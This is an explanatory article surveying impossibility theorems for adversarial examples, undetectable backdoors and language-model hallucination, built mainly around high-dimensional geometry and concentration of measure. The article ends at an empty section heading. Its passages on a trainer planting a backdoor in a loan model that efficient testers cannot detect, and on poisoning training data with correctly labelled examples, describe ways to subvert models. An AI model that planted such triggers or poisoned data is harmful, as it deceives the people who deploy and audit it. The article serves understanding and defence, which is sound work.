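# Impossibility Theorems for Adversarial Examples, Undetectable Backdoors and Hallucination

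## What an impossibility theorem claims and what it leaves open

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nobody can solve a certain problem under stated conditions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine whether every other program will ever stop. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates meets a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects several dozen such results relevant to artificial intelligence. Three groups of theorems in this tradition concern practical failures of machine learning: altered images that a classifier gets wrong, hidden triggers in a trained model, and false statements from a language model.

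*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph that an image classifier labels "ox". After small changes to the pixels, the classifier labels it "traffic light", though a person still sees the ox. An adversarial example is an input like this one, which a small, bounded change causes the classifier to mislabel. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make.

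The hidden trigger comes from a thought experiment in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications that it held back. But the firm has built in a rule that makes the model approve any loan if the last few digits of the requested amount take certain values, which only the firm can compute. Such a rule is called a backdoor, and it lets the firm sell approvals.

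A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and asked for a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

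The geometric claim is that if images are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, any classifier will have at least one class in which it mislabels most images, either outright or after a small change. The cryptographic claim is that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester will detect, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The statistical claim is that a language model must hallucinate about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, if its probabilities match the frequencies in the source of its training text. Its hallucination rate on such facts can't be far below the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

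People often cite results like these as proof that a failure is permanent. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions an encyclopedia article and a journalist's report that treat a related theorem as a fundamental limit; the journalist wrote that hallucinations "can't be stopped". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a similar but broader argument that nobody can control AI, because control requires solving sub-problems that other theorems show to be unsolvable. That inference works only if the larger problem requires solving the sub-problem in exactly the form that the theorem covers. Turing's theorem rules out a universal method for deciding whether programs stop, but programmers can still prove that particular programs do. Brcic and Yampolskiy found a gap of this kind in one proof that humans cannot control a superior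 intelligence. The proof rules out only perfect control by literal command, and it would rule that out for human subordinates too.

The people who prove the theorems tend to be more careful. Kalai and Vempala (2024) titled their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but they warn readers not to take the result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, is ill-posed.

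### Classifiers, distances, texts and hard problems

A classifier takes an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel or colour value. This list is a point in an n-dimensional cube. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images, n = 3,072. The classifier labels every point in the cube, which divides the cube into one region per label. Most of these points look like static, but they get labels too. An image x of class c has an adversarial example if some point within distance ε of x lies outside the region labelled c.

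"Distance" can mean several things. For a change z = (z₁, …, zₙ), the usual measures are:

- ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line length, √(z₁² + … + zₙ²);
- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number;
- ℓ0, the count of numbers changed, however large each change is.

A theorem about one norm may be of little use for another, because the norms permit different changes. Adding 0.01 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.55 and an ℓ0 distance of 3,072. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. A budget of 0.03 in ℓ∞ therefore permits the first change and forbids the second, while a budget of 1 in ℓ0 does the opposite.

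A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, divide the plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and define the error rate as the total probability that the model places on the errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. If a model is asked for a birthday that was not in its training data and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its error rate on that question is 364/365, or 99.7%.

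The backdoor theorems also need a cryptographic hardness assumption, which is an assumption that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One such assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Another is that no efficient algorithm can estimate, even roughly, the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use assumptions like these to prove that two sources of objects are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that every efficient test accepts objects from both almost equally often, with a difference that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the problem size. Nobody has proved the assumptions, so every theorem built on them is conditional. Confidence in them rests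 on long and unsuccessful attempts to break them.

### Existence, rate and cost

The weakest impossibility result is that some input fails. Any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and an arbitrarily small change can flip the label of an input right beside it. This is true even of a flawless classifier, so it is no cause for alarm. An equally weak result holds for language models. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model that gives every string some positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability, but if that probability is tiny, hallucinations will be rare.

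Proving that most inputs fail requires stronger assumptions than proving that some input fails. Shafahi and colleagues prove both kinds of statement. To show that at least one image of a class has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 budget of ε, they need the class to occupy at least ½·exp(−πε²) of the cube, which is about 2% for ε = 1, and the classifier to assign that class less than half of the cube. To show it for most images of the class, they need a limit on how concentrated the class can be in any one spot. Even when the stronger statement holds, the classifier may label every unaltered photograph correctly while nearly all of them have an adversarial example within the budget.

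A failure rate, by contrast, weighs each failure by how often it comes up. Suppose all possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users ask question k with probability 1/2ᵏ. A model that fails on every question from the 31st onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but a user meets a failure only about once in a billion tries. Suzuki and colleagues use this possibility to argue that a proof of infinitely many hallucinations has little practical importance. Their argument is sound when questions arrive by chance, but not when an opponent picks the input. In the loan example, very few ordinary applications are backdoored, so the bank measures a failure rate near zero, but the firm's paying customers still get their loans every time.

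That example also raises the question of how much computation someone would need to find a failure. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a model in which every input has a backdoored neighbour, yet without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the tampered model and the original disagree. The difficulty of finding failures can also protect a defender. Goldwasser and colleagues describe earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who built classifiers that have adversarial examples, but no efficient attacker can find them.

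The word "some" can also refer to a possible world instead of an input. For any model that always names a date, there is some list of birthdays on which it is wrong every time, because each true date can be chosen to differ from the model's answer. The existence of such a list doesn't show whether the model is wrong about the actual birthdays. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, avoid this problem by drawing each correct answer at random and proving a bound that holds with at least 99% probability over the draw. This is a stronger result because it shows that the model fails in nearly every possible world, not just in one designed to defeat it.

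### What to ask of each theorem

Four questions help in interpreting any of these theorems. Is its conclusion about whether failures exist, how often they occur, or how hard they are to detect or prevent? What counts as a failure? What does the proof assume about the world? What does it assume about the model or the attacker?

An impossibility theorem can define failure broadly. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework of Kalai and Vempala contains no notion of meaning or truth. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it outputs a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to counting every kind of error as a hallucination, and adds that a model could avoid many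 supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". The geometric theorems count plain mistakes alongside adversarial examples. They have to, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary and no attacker can change its answer, even though it mislabels every input from the other classes.

Impossibility theorems often depend heavily on assumptions about the world. The well-known "no free lunch" theorems, for example, show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Machine learning works anyway because the problems people care about have structure, and an even average over all problems does not describe them. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey found that some impossibility theorems carry implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. The assumptions in the three groups here are mostly explicit,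 which makes them easier to check: the images of a class must not be too concentrated, certain computational problems must be hard, and the training data must contain no clue about which unseen statements are true.

The geometric proofs assume that the classifier gives a real label to every point of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier with a "don't know" label could escape them, since it might give real labels to only a small part of the cube, though an attacker could still make it less useful by pushing good images into the "don't know" region. The backdoor theorems, by contrast, show what a dishonest trainer can do. They do not imply that any given model contains a backdoor, and they assume that the tester is limited to efficient computation. Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish problems in which the information is lost, so that no amount of work recovers it, from problems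 in which the only obstacle is limited resources. Undetectable backdoors are of the second kind.

A toy case shows how much an assumption about the model can carry. Take a language model that answers "I don't know" to everything. It never hallucinates. Any theorem that forces hallucination must therefore exclude this model somewhere, and the place to look is generative calibration: among statements that a model generates with about the same probability, that probability must match their average frequency in the source of the training text. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 1% of the source. The toy model produces it with probability 1, so its miscalibration is 0.99. The bounds have roughly the form

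hallucination rate ≥ (share of training examples whose fact appears once) − (miscalibration) − (small corrections).

At most 99% of the training examples state any fact, so the right-hand side is zero or less and the theorem does not constrain the toy model.

A model that recites randomly chosen training texts, all of them true, never hallucinates either. The source gives some probability, called the missing mass, to facts that the training data lack. The model gives those facts none, so its miscalibration is at least as large as the missing mass. The share of facts seen once estimates the missing mass, so subtracting the miscalibration from that share again leaves essentially nothing.

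Calibration does not exclude one other error-free model, a perfect copy of the source, which is calibrated and always right. The proof rules this model out by assuming that unseen birthdays are arbitrary. Nobody can learn an arbitrary date from data that omit it, so no training procedure can arrive at the perfect copy except by luck. Developers can't change that, but they can give up calibration. Kalai and Vempala observe that further training after the initial phase already sacrifices some calibration to reduce hallucinations.

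## Why high-dimensional geometry can force adversarial examples

A slightly altered photograph of an ox still shows an ox, so if the classifier's answer changes, the new answer is wrong. The geometric theorems also cover inputs where a small change can turn a member of one class into a real member of another, so the new answer can be correct. Definitions differ on whether such a change counts as an attack.

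### Comparing the new answer with the old one or with the truth

Suppose a classifier gives an input x the label h(x), the true class of x is c(x), and x′ is the input after a change within the budget. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of adversarial examples by what they compare h(x′) with. Under the prediction-change definition, x′ is an adversarial example if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the attacker only has to change the label the classifier gives. Under the error-region definition, x′ is an adversarial example if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the attacker has to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. Some researchers instead compare h(x′) with c(x), treating x′ as a damaged copy of x from which the classifier should recover the original class.

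All of these definitions agree when the classifier is right about x and the change leaves the true class alone. This is usually true of a good classifier and a photograph with invisible changes, but in other settings the definitions can give very different results. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, and the true class is "yes" exactly when the first two bits are both 1. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples at any budget. But three quarters of all strings begin with 11, 10 or 01, and in each of these, flipping a single bit can change the true class and the classifier's answer with it. Under the prediction-change definition, three quarters of inputs therefore have an adversarial example at a budget of one bit.

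The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A flawed classifier that reads only the first bit correctly answers "yes" to a string that begins with 11. Flipping the second bit changes the true class to "no", but the classifier still answers "yes". Its prediction has not changed, so only the error-region definition counts this as a failure.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. But a perfect classifier has no error region, so any impossibility theorem that uses this definition can apply only to classifiers that already make some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues instead compare the new label with the class of the original point, so their theorems also apply to perfect classifiers.

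### The sphere theorem

The proof is shortest for data on the unit sphere in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface. Each class has a density bound V, which is its highest density relative to a uniform distribution over the sphere. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V = 1, and one spread evenly over 1% of it has V = 100. The classifier can divide the sphere into regions of any shape. The theorem applies to any class c whose region covers at most half of the sphere. At most one class can have a larger region, so in a ten-class problem the theorem applies to at least nine classes.

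Let R be the region labelled c, and let R̄ be the rest of the sphere. A member of class c that lies in R̄ already has the wrong label, and one that lies in R but within ε of R̄ has an adversarial example. Only members farther than ε from R̄ are safe, so the problem is to find how much of the sphere lies in the ε-expansion of R̄, the set of all points within ε of R̄.

An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the size of R̄'s ε-expansion, however intricate the classifier's boundaries are. In the familiar plane version, the circle has the shortest perimeter of all figures with a given area. Paul Lévy's version for the sphere implies that if a set covers at least half of the sphere, its ε-expansion is at least as large as that of a half sphere. R̄ covers at least half, so this bound applies to it.

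It remains to work out how much a half sphere grows. Its ε-expansion covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. In high dimensions this is almost everything. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, which is 0.03 when n = 1,000. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction one takes as north. A half sphere that grows by 0.1 past the equator swallows the band. This is concentration of measure at work: almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny.

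The safe points thus take up at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. Members of class c may cluster there, but their density is never more than V times that of a uniform spread, so the share of the class that is safe is at most V times the safe area. With probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

a random member of class c is either mislabelled already or has an adversarial example within ε.

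For n = 1,000 the formula gives these values:

| Budget ε | Largest possible safe area | Guarantee for a uniform class | Density bound at which the guarantee vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 82% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.42% | 99.6% | 236 |
| 0.2 | about one billionth | over 99.9999% | about 760 million |

Two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.57 apart, so a budget of 0.1 is small. With that budget, at least 99.6% of a uniform class is mislabelled or open to attack. For a class with V = 100, the guarantee drops to 58%. Once V passes 236, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

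Robustness is sometimes possible beyond that point. Let class c fill the cap of points whose first coordinate is greater than 0.1, and let the classifier give the label c to the whole half sphere where the first coordinate is positive. Every member of the class is then more than 0.1 from the boundary, so none has an adversarial example. The cap covers a little under 0.08% of the sphere, so V is about 1,300. For V between 236 and 1,300, the formula gives no guarantee. But it overstates the safe area by a factor of about five, so some members of such a class may well be vulnerable for any classifier.

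The theorem does not always force an error. For example, suppose a sphere is split into two half spheres, with one class spread evenly over each, and the classifier is perfect. Here V = 2, and at least 99.2% of each class lies within 0.1 of the boundary. But every point across the boundary belongs to the other class, so the classifier labels it correctly and has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

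A large enough gap between the classes makes a robust classifier possible. If every member of each class is more than 2ε from every member of the others, a classifier can give each point the label of the nearest class, and no change of size ε or less will alter its answer for any member. The theorem still holds, so it must guarantee nothing for at least one class. On the 1,000-dimensional sphere, this means that two classes more than 0.2 apart can't both have a density bound below 236.

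### From the sphere to the pixel cube

On the sphere, the half sphere expands the least, but no simple shape does so in the cube of possible images. Shafahi and colleagues therefore use an inequality for the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in n dimensions. Among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) expands the least. Shafahi and colleagues replace each Gaussian coordinate with its percentile, a number between 0 and 1. This turns the Gaussian distribution into a uniform distribution over the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. If a set fills half of the cube, expanding it by ε therefore makes its volume at least as large as the Gaussian probability of a half-space that starts with probability one half and expands by √(2π)·ε.

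The remaining steps are the same as on the sphere. Let U be the density bound of a class whose region covers at most half of the cube. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, a random member is mislabelled or has an adversarial example with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) identify this as a typographical error, since the proof yields −πε². The correction matters for small perturbation budgets. At ε = 0.5, the guarantee becomes vacuous once the density bound reaches about 6.9, whereas the printed formula would put that threshold at about 15.

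Although the number of dimensions n no longer appears in the formula, a fixed ε is a smaller relative change as n grows, because the cube's longest diagonal has length √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. At ε = 1, the guarantee for a uniform class is already 99.3%.

Images from a uniform class look like static, however, and modest restrictions on the pixels make the density bound enormous. If a class spreads evenly over nine tenths of the range of each of the 3,072 values, its density bound is (1/0.9)³⁰⁷², or roughly 10¹⁴⁰. The guarantee then applies only at budgets of about 10.1 or more, enough to shift every value by 0.18. If the class uses half of each range, the guarantee starts at a budget of about 26, enough to shift every value by 0.47. A change of that size is obvious and could replace the image with a different one.

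The theorem is weaker still in ℓ∞, which limits the largest change to any single value. A change with ℓ2 length ε never alters a single value by more than ε, so the ℓ2 guarantee carries over unchanged. But while an ℓ2 budget of 5 may be reasonable, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 already lets the attacker replace the image entirely. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the formula gives a negative number even for a uniform class, and the exact Gaussian calculation behind it gives 53%. The classifier assigns at least half of the cube to other classes, so it mislabels at least 50% of a uniform class before any attack, and the budget raises that minimum by three percentage points.

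A better proof couldn't strengthen this result by much, because the theorem has to hold for every classifier, including very crude ones. For example, suppose the inputs are uniformly random and a classifier only checks whether one pixel value is above 0.5. An ℓ∞ change of 0.03 moves that value by at most 0.03, so it can flip the output only for the few inputs whose value is already within 0.03 of 0.5. A classifier that checks whether the average of all 3,072 values is above 0.5 is far more fragile. The average is rarely more than about 0.015 from 0.5, so shifting every value by 0.03 can flip almost every output. Trained networks combine many pixels, so they could be as fragile in ℓ∞ as the averaging classifier, but the theorem doesn't show that they must be.

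Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for ℓ0, where the attacker may change a limited number of values by any amount. If ε is now that number, the probability that a random member is mislabelled or open to attack is at least

1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/n).

For an image with 3,072 values and a uniform class, a budget of 100 changed values gives a guarantee of 92%, but the guarantee falls to zero if the density bound is 13. With a budget of 200, it falls to zero only when the density bound reaches about 226,000. The budget needed for a given guarantee grows only as √n, where n is the number of values in the image. If the density bound stays fixed, the attacker therefore has to change a smaller fraction of the image as images get larger.

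### Starting from a small error

Under the error-region definition, the same geometry connects robustness with ordinary accuracy. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem in which a classifier must distinguish two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. But when they searched along the inner sphere for mistakes, they found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

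Their theorem explains how errors can be rare yet close to a typical point. If a model mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ in the upper tail of a bell curve. The proof uses another isoperimetric result, which shows that, for a given μ, this average distance is largest when the errors form a single round cap. Even that cap reaches nearly to the equator, because most of the sphere's area lies near the equator in high dimensions.

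The upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error rises slowly as accuracy improves. In 500 dimensions, it is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 at an error rate of one in 10 million, so cutting errors by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles it. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs and found that all came close to the bound, so a better architecture would have gained little robustness at the same error rate.

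A classifier that made no errors would have no adversarial examples, and training can achieve this on this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which let them check exactly whether the network made any errors. With unlimited training data, it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but the ellipsoid was the wrong shape along most of its axes and the network still had adversarial examples. They conclude that even if similar bounds hold for real data, defence is still possible but would require better generalization.

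In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument from spheres to any space with enough concentration. They measure concentration with a function α(ε), which is the largest probability that can remain outside a set after it is expanded by ε, given that the set originally held at least half of the probability. On the 1,000-dimensional sphere, α(0.1) is at most 0.42%. They proved that if a classifier's error rate is greater than α(ε), then more than half of all inputs lie within ε of an error, and all but a fraction α(ε) lie within 2ε.

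The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs, by probability, were farther than ε from every error. Expanding this set by ε would leave at most α(ε) of the probability outside. The errors have more probability than that, so at least one would be in the expanded set, within ε of an input that was supposed to be farther away. More than half of the inputs must therefore lie within ε of an error. Expanding this larger set by ε also leaves at most α(ε) of the probability outside, so all but at most a share α(ε) of the inputs lie within 2ε of an error.

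On the 1,000-dimensional sphere, if a classifier has an error rate of 0.5%, then at least 99.6% of inputs therefore lie within 0.2 of an error. By the same theorem, to keep half of the inputs more than 0.5 away from any error, the classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻⁵⁴. Sampling could not confirm a rate that low, so a developer would probably have to prove the classifier correct instead.

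Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that "error" can stand for any undesired region. If it stands for the region that another class truly occupies, and that class fills more than 0.42% of the sphere, then 99.6% of the sphere lies within 0.2 of a real member of that class. The more widely classes spread, the more often a small change to an input changes its true class.

Many spaces are concentrated in this way, including cubes, balls and Gaussian distributions. The most general example is a product space, in which the n coordinates of an input are independent and can each follow any distribution. Distance here is the number of coordinates that differ, called the Hamming distance. With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of inputs by changing at most 304 coordinates. For fair coin flips, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that about 234 changes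 suffice for 99% of inputs and about 117 for half of them. Photographs do not form a product space, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

Theorists usually assume that each example in a training set is drawn independently. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this assumption to prove a result about poisoning, in which the attacker influences a model only through its training data. The result applies to any deterministic learning algorithm and any bad outcome, such as a wrong answer on one chosen input. If the outcome happens for 1% of training sets of a million examples, an attacker can raise its chance to 99% by replacing about 3,000 examples with others, all correctly labelled. The attacker has to see the whole training set first and then find the right replacements.

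All these proofs show only that a bad point exists nearby, so a defender can still hope that no efficient algorithm can find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) weakens that hope for product spaces by presenting attacks that run in polynomial time for any non-negligible error rate.

### Images generated from random codes

Density bounds are hard to apply to photographs, which may occupy a thin surface within the cube. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth generator turns a code of d independent Gaussian numbers into an image. Smooth here means that moving the code by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L. Many image-generating networks work from Gaussian codes, and their designers often show that small steps in the code change the picture gradually.

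Each code produces one image, which gets one label, so any image classifier also classifies codes. The Gaussian inequality from the cube proof therefore applies to the code space. If no class has more than half of the probability, most codes are within a distance of 2 from a code with a different label, and the corresponding images are at most 2L apart. The simplest form of the bound shows that a random code has at least an 83% chance of being this close, and a sharper form for two equally likely classes gives 95%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about √d. If L = 1, a change of length 2 is 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and only 2% for d = 10,000.

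This result uses the prediction-change definition, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. The changes it considers turn one generated image into another, so the attacker never has to leave the data distribution. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a defender can limit what an attacker gains by leaving it. If the defender first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator could produce, the resulting classifier is at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as the original was to changes within the distribution. They also prove that two accurate classifiers usually share adversarial examples. If the two disagree on at most 1% of images, a single change of length 2L fools both with a probability of at least 81%.

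The theorem holds for any classifier, including a person. If natural images came from a smooth generator with long codes, small changes would alter what a person sees in most of them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either human vision has this weakness too, or no smooth generator with long codes describes natural images. Everyday experience favours the second option, at least for changes that people can't notice, because shifting a few pixels doesn't make a person see an ox as a traffic light. A realistic generator would then need shorter codes or sudden jumps between classes, and either weakens the bound.

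### What the guarantees depend on

The results share a geometric core but differ in their assumptions:

| | Data | Classifier | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | On a sphere or in a cube, with a bounded density | Any, even a perfect one | Leaves the region with the original class's label |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on each of two concentric spheres | Any that makes some errors | Reaches an error |
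| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth images of Gaussian codes | Any that gives no label to more than half of the images | Changes the label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Any with an error rate above α(ε) | Reaches an error |

The cube theorem's guarantee depends on how widely the data spread. If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, their density is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the surface and makes the density finite. This is correct, but the density is still too high for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Noise of at most 0.05 in either direction spreads a single CIFAR-10 image over a tenth of each value's range, which gives a density bound of 10³⁰⁷².

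The cube theorem also assumes that the classifier gives every point a real label, so a classifier can avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "I don't know" for some points. An attacker may still force that answer, but it is often less harmful than a wrong label.

The guarantee also depends on the norm and the budget, and it jumps from zero to nearly 100% as the budget grows. If a class's density bound makes the cube theorem's guarantee exactly zero at an ℓ2 budget of 10, the guarantee is 99.8% at a budget of 10.1. Two people whose limits for a small change differ by 1% could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether adversarial examples are inevitable.

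This is why Shafahi and colleagues call the question ill-posed. Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but that limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can calculate the limit for them. Shafahi and colleagues guess that it may be far worse for complex images than intuition suggests. The cube theorem can't answer the question, since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimate that real image classes occupy too little of the cube for its guarantee to apply to changes of realistic size.

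## Whether real images meet the geometric assumptions

The geometric theorems apply to data that spread widely through the space of possible images, but photographs may not spread that widely. Researchers have tested this by estimating how fast regions of real images expand and how much of the pixel cube a class of images fills.

### Searching for errors that stay out of reach

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of images. An attacker succeeds on every image within ε of an error, so the attack's success rate is the share of images in the ε-expansion of the error region. Geometry rules out robustness only if every region that holds 5% of the images expands to hold most of them. A single region of that size whose ε-expansion stays small is enough to show that geometry doesn't rule out robustness.

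Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a search problem. Among all regions that contain at least a share α of the images, let h(α, ε) be the smallest share contained in a region's ε-expansion. Under the error-region definition, the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at least α is 1 − h(α, ε). This maximum is the intrinsic robustness of the data, and it is taken over all such classifiers, including any that could not be learned.

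Nobody knows the true distribution of images or can search every possible region, so Mahloujifar and colleagues worked with a sample of images and considered only simple regions. They used unions of balls for ℓ2 and everything outside a set of boxes for ℓ∞. With T balls or boxes and at least T⁴ images, their estimate converges to the true value as T grows. They also tried regions defined by a neural network, but the results on the training images did not hold for new ones.

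For ℓ∞, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. The errors have to go where images are sparse, because an error region that touched a dense cluster would quickly cover it when expanded. On CIFAR-10, with α set to 5%, they found an error region that held 5.9% of test images and grew to 18.1% when expanded by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget. The geometric limit on robust accuracy is therefore at least about 82%, and it could be higher because the search may have missed better regions.

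In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found better regions by using half-spaces. A half-space is the set of all images x with w·x + b ≤ 0, for some list of weights w and number b. The ℓ∞ distance from an image x outside the half-space to the half-space is (w·x + b) divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Expanding a half-space therefore gives another half-space, and it is easy to count the images inside it. To choose the weights, they started from the directions in which the images vary most.

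A simple half-space shows why this works. Suppose the error region is the darkest 5% of images, measured by the average of their 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the average by about 0.03, so the expansion adds only images whose average is within 0.03 of the cut-off. If the images were random static, the expansion would add nearly all of them, because their averages hardly vary. Photographs vary far more in brightness, since neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together, so the expansion would add a smaller share of them.

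Prescott and colleagues tested their half-space method on a 784-dimensional Gaussian distribution, for which they could calculate the true value of h. With α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, that value is 25.95%. Their method gave 26.37%, while the older method gave 89.75%. On real images, their method also gave a much lower estimate of the minimum adversarial risk (the share of images on which an attacker succeeds) than the older method. The table includes MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

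| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Assumed ordinary error rate (α) | Lowest risk found with boxes | Lowest risk found with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, concentration therefore does not rule out a robust accuracy of about 93.7%. Most of the remaining 6.3% is errors the classifier makes without any attack.

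The new method also overturned an earlier conclusion about MNIST. Mahloujifar and colleagues had compared their estimates with networks trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST, such a network had an adversarial risk of 10.7%, which seemed near the limit because boxes gave 8.3% at a similar ordinary error rate. Half-spaces gave 1.8%, which shows that there was much more room for improvement.

The classifier behind these figures is hypothetical. It gives the true label outside the error region and a wrong label inside it, so building it would require knowing the true label of every possible image. Prescott and colleagues say such a classifier may or may not be learnable. Their result rules out concentration as the main reason current classifiers are fragile on these datasets, but it does not show how to make them robust.

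### Errors on ambiguous images

The search doesn't use labels, so it can put the errors in implausible places. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The small region that expands most slowly is a half-space at the outer edge of one cloud. A classifier with that error region would classify every borderline case correctly but misclassify points far from the boundary between the classes, which even a simple learning algorithm should get right.

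Zhang and Evans therefore added a requirement that the errors fall on ambiguous images. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any one other label).

An image's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if people split evenly between it and one other, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. The images that the best trained models misclassified had much higher average uncertainty than random sets of images. Zhang and Evans then searched for slowly expanding regions with roughly the same average uncertainty as the misclassified images.

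The resulting limits on robust accuracy were much lower than Prescott and colleagues' estimates, both at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and at 0.5 in ℓ2. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain the fragility of trained models better than concentration does. But their limit covers only classifiers that err on images about as ambiguous as those the studied models got wrong, so a classifier that handled ambiguous images better could exceed it. They also found that trained models' accuracy depends heavily on label uncertainty, with or without an attack, so they recommend letting classifiers abstain on uncertain images.

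### More pixels without more complexity

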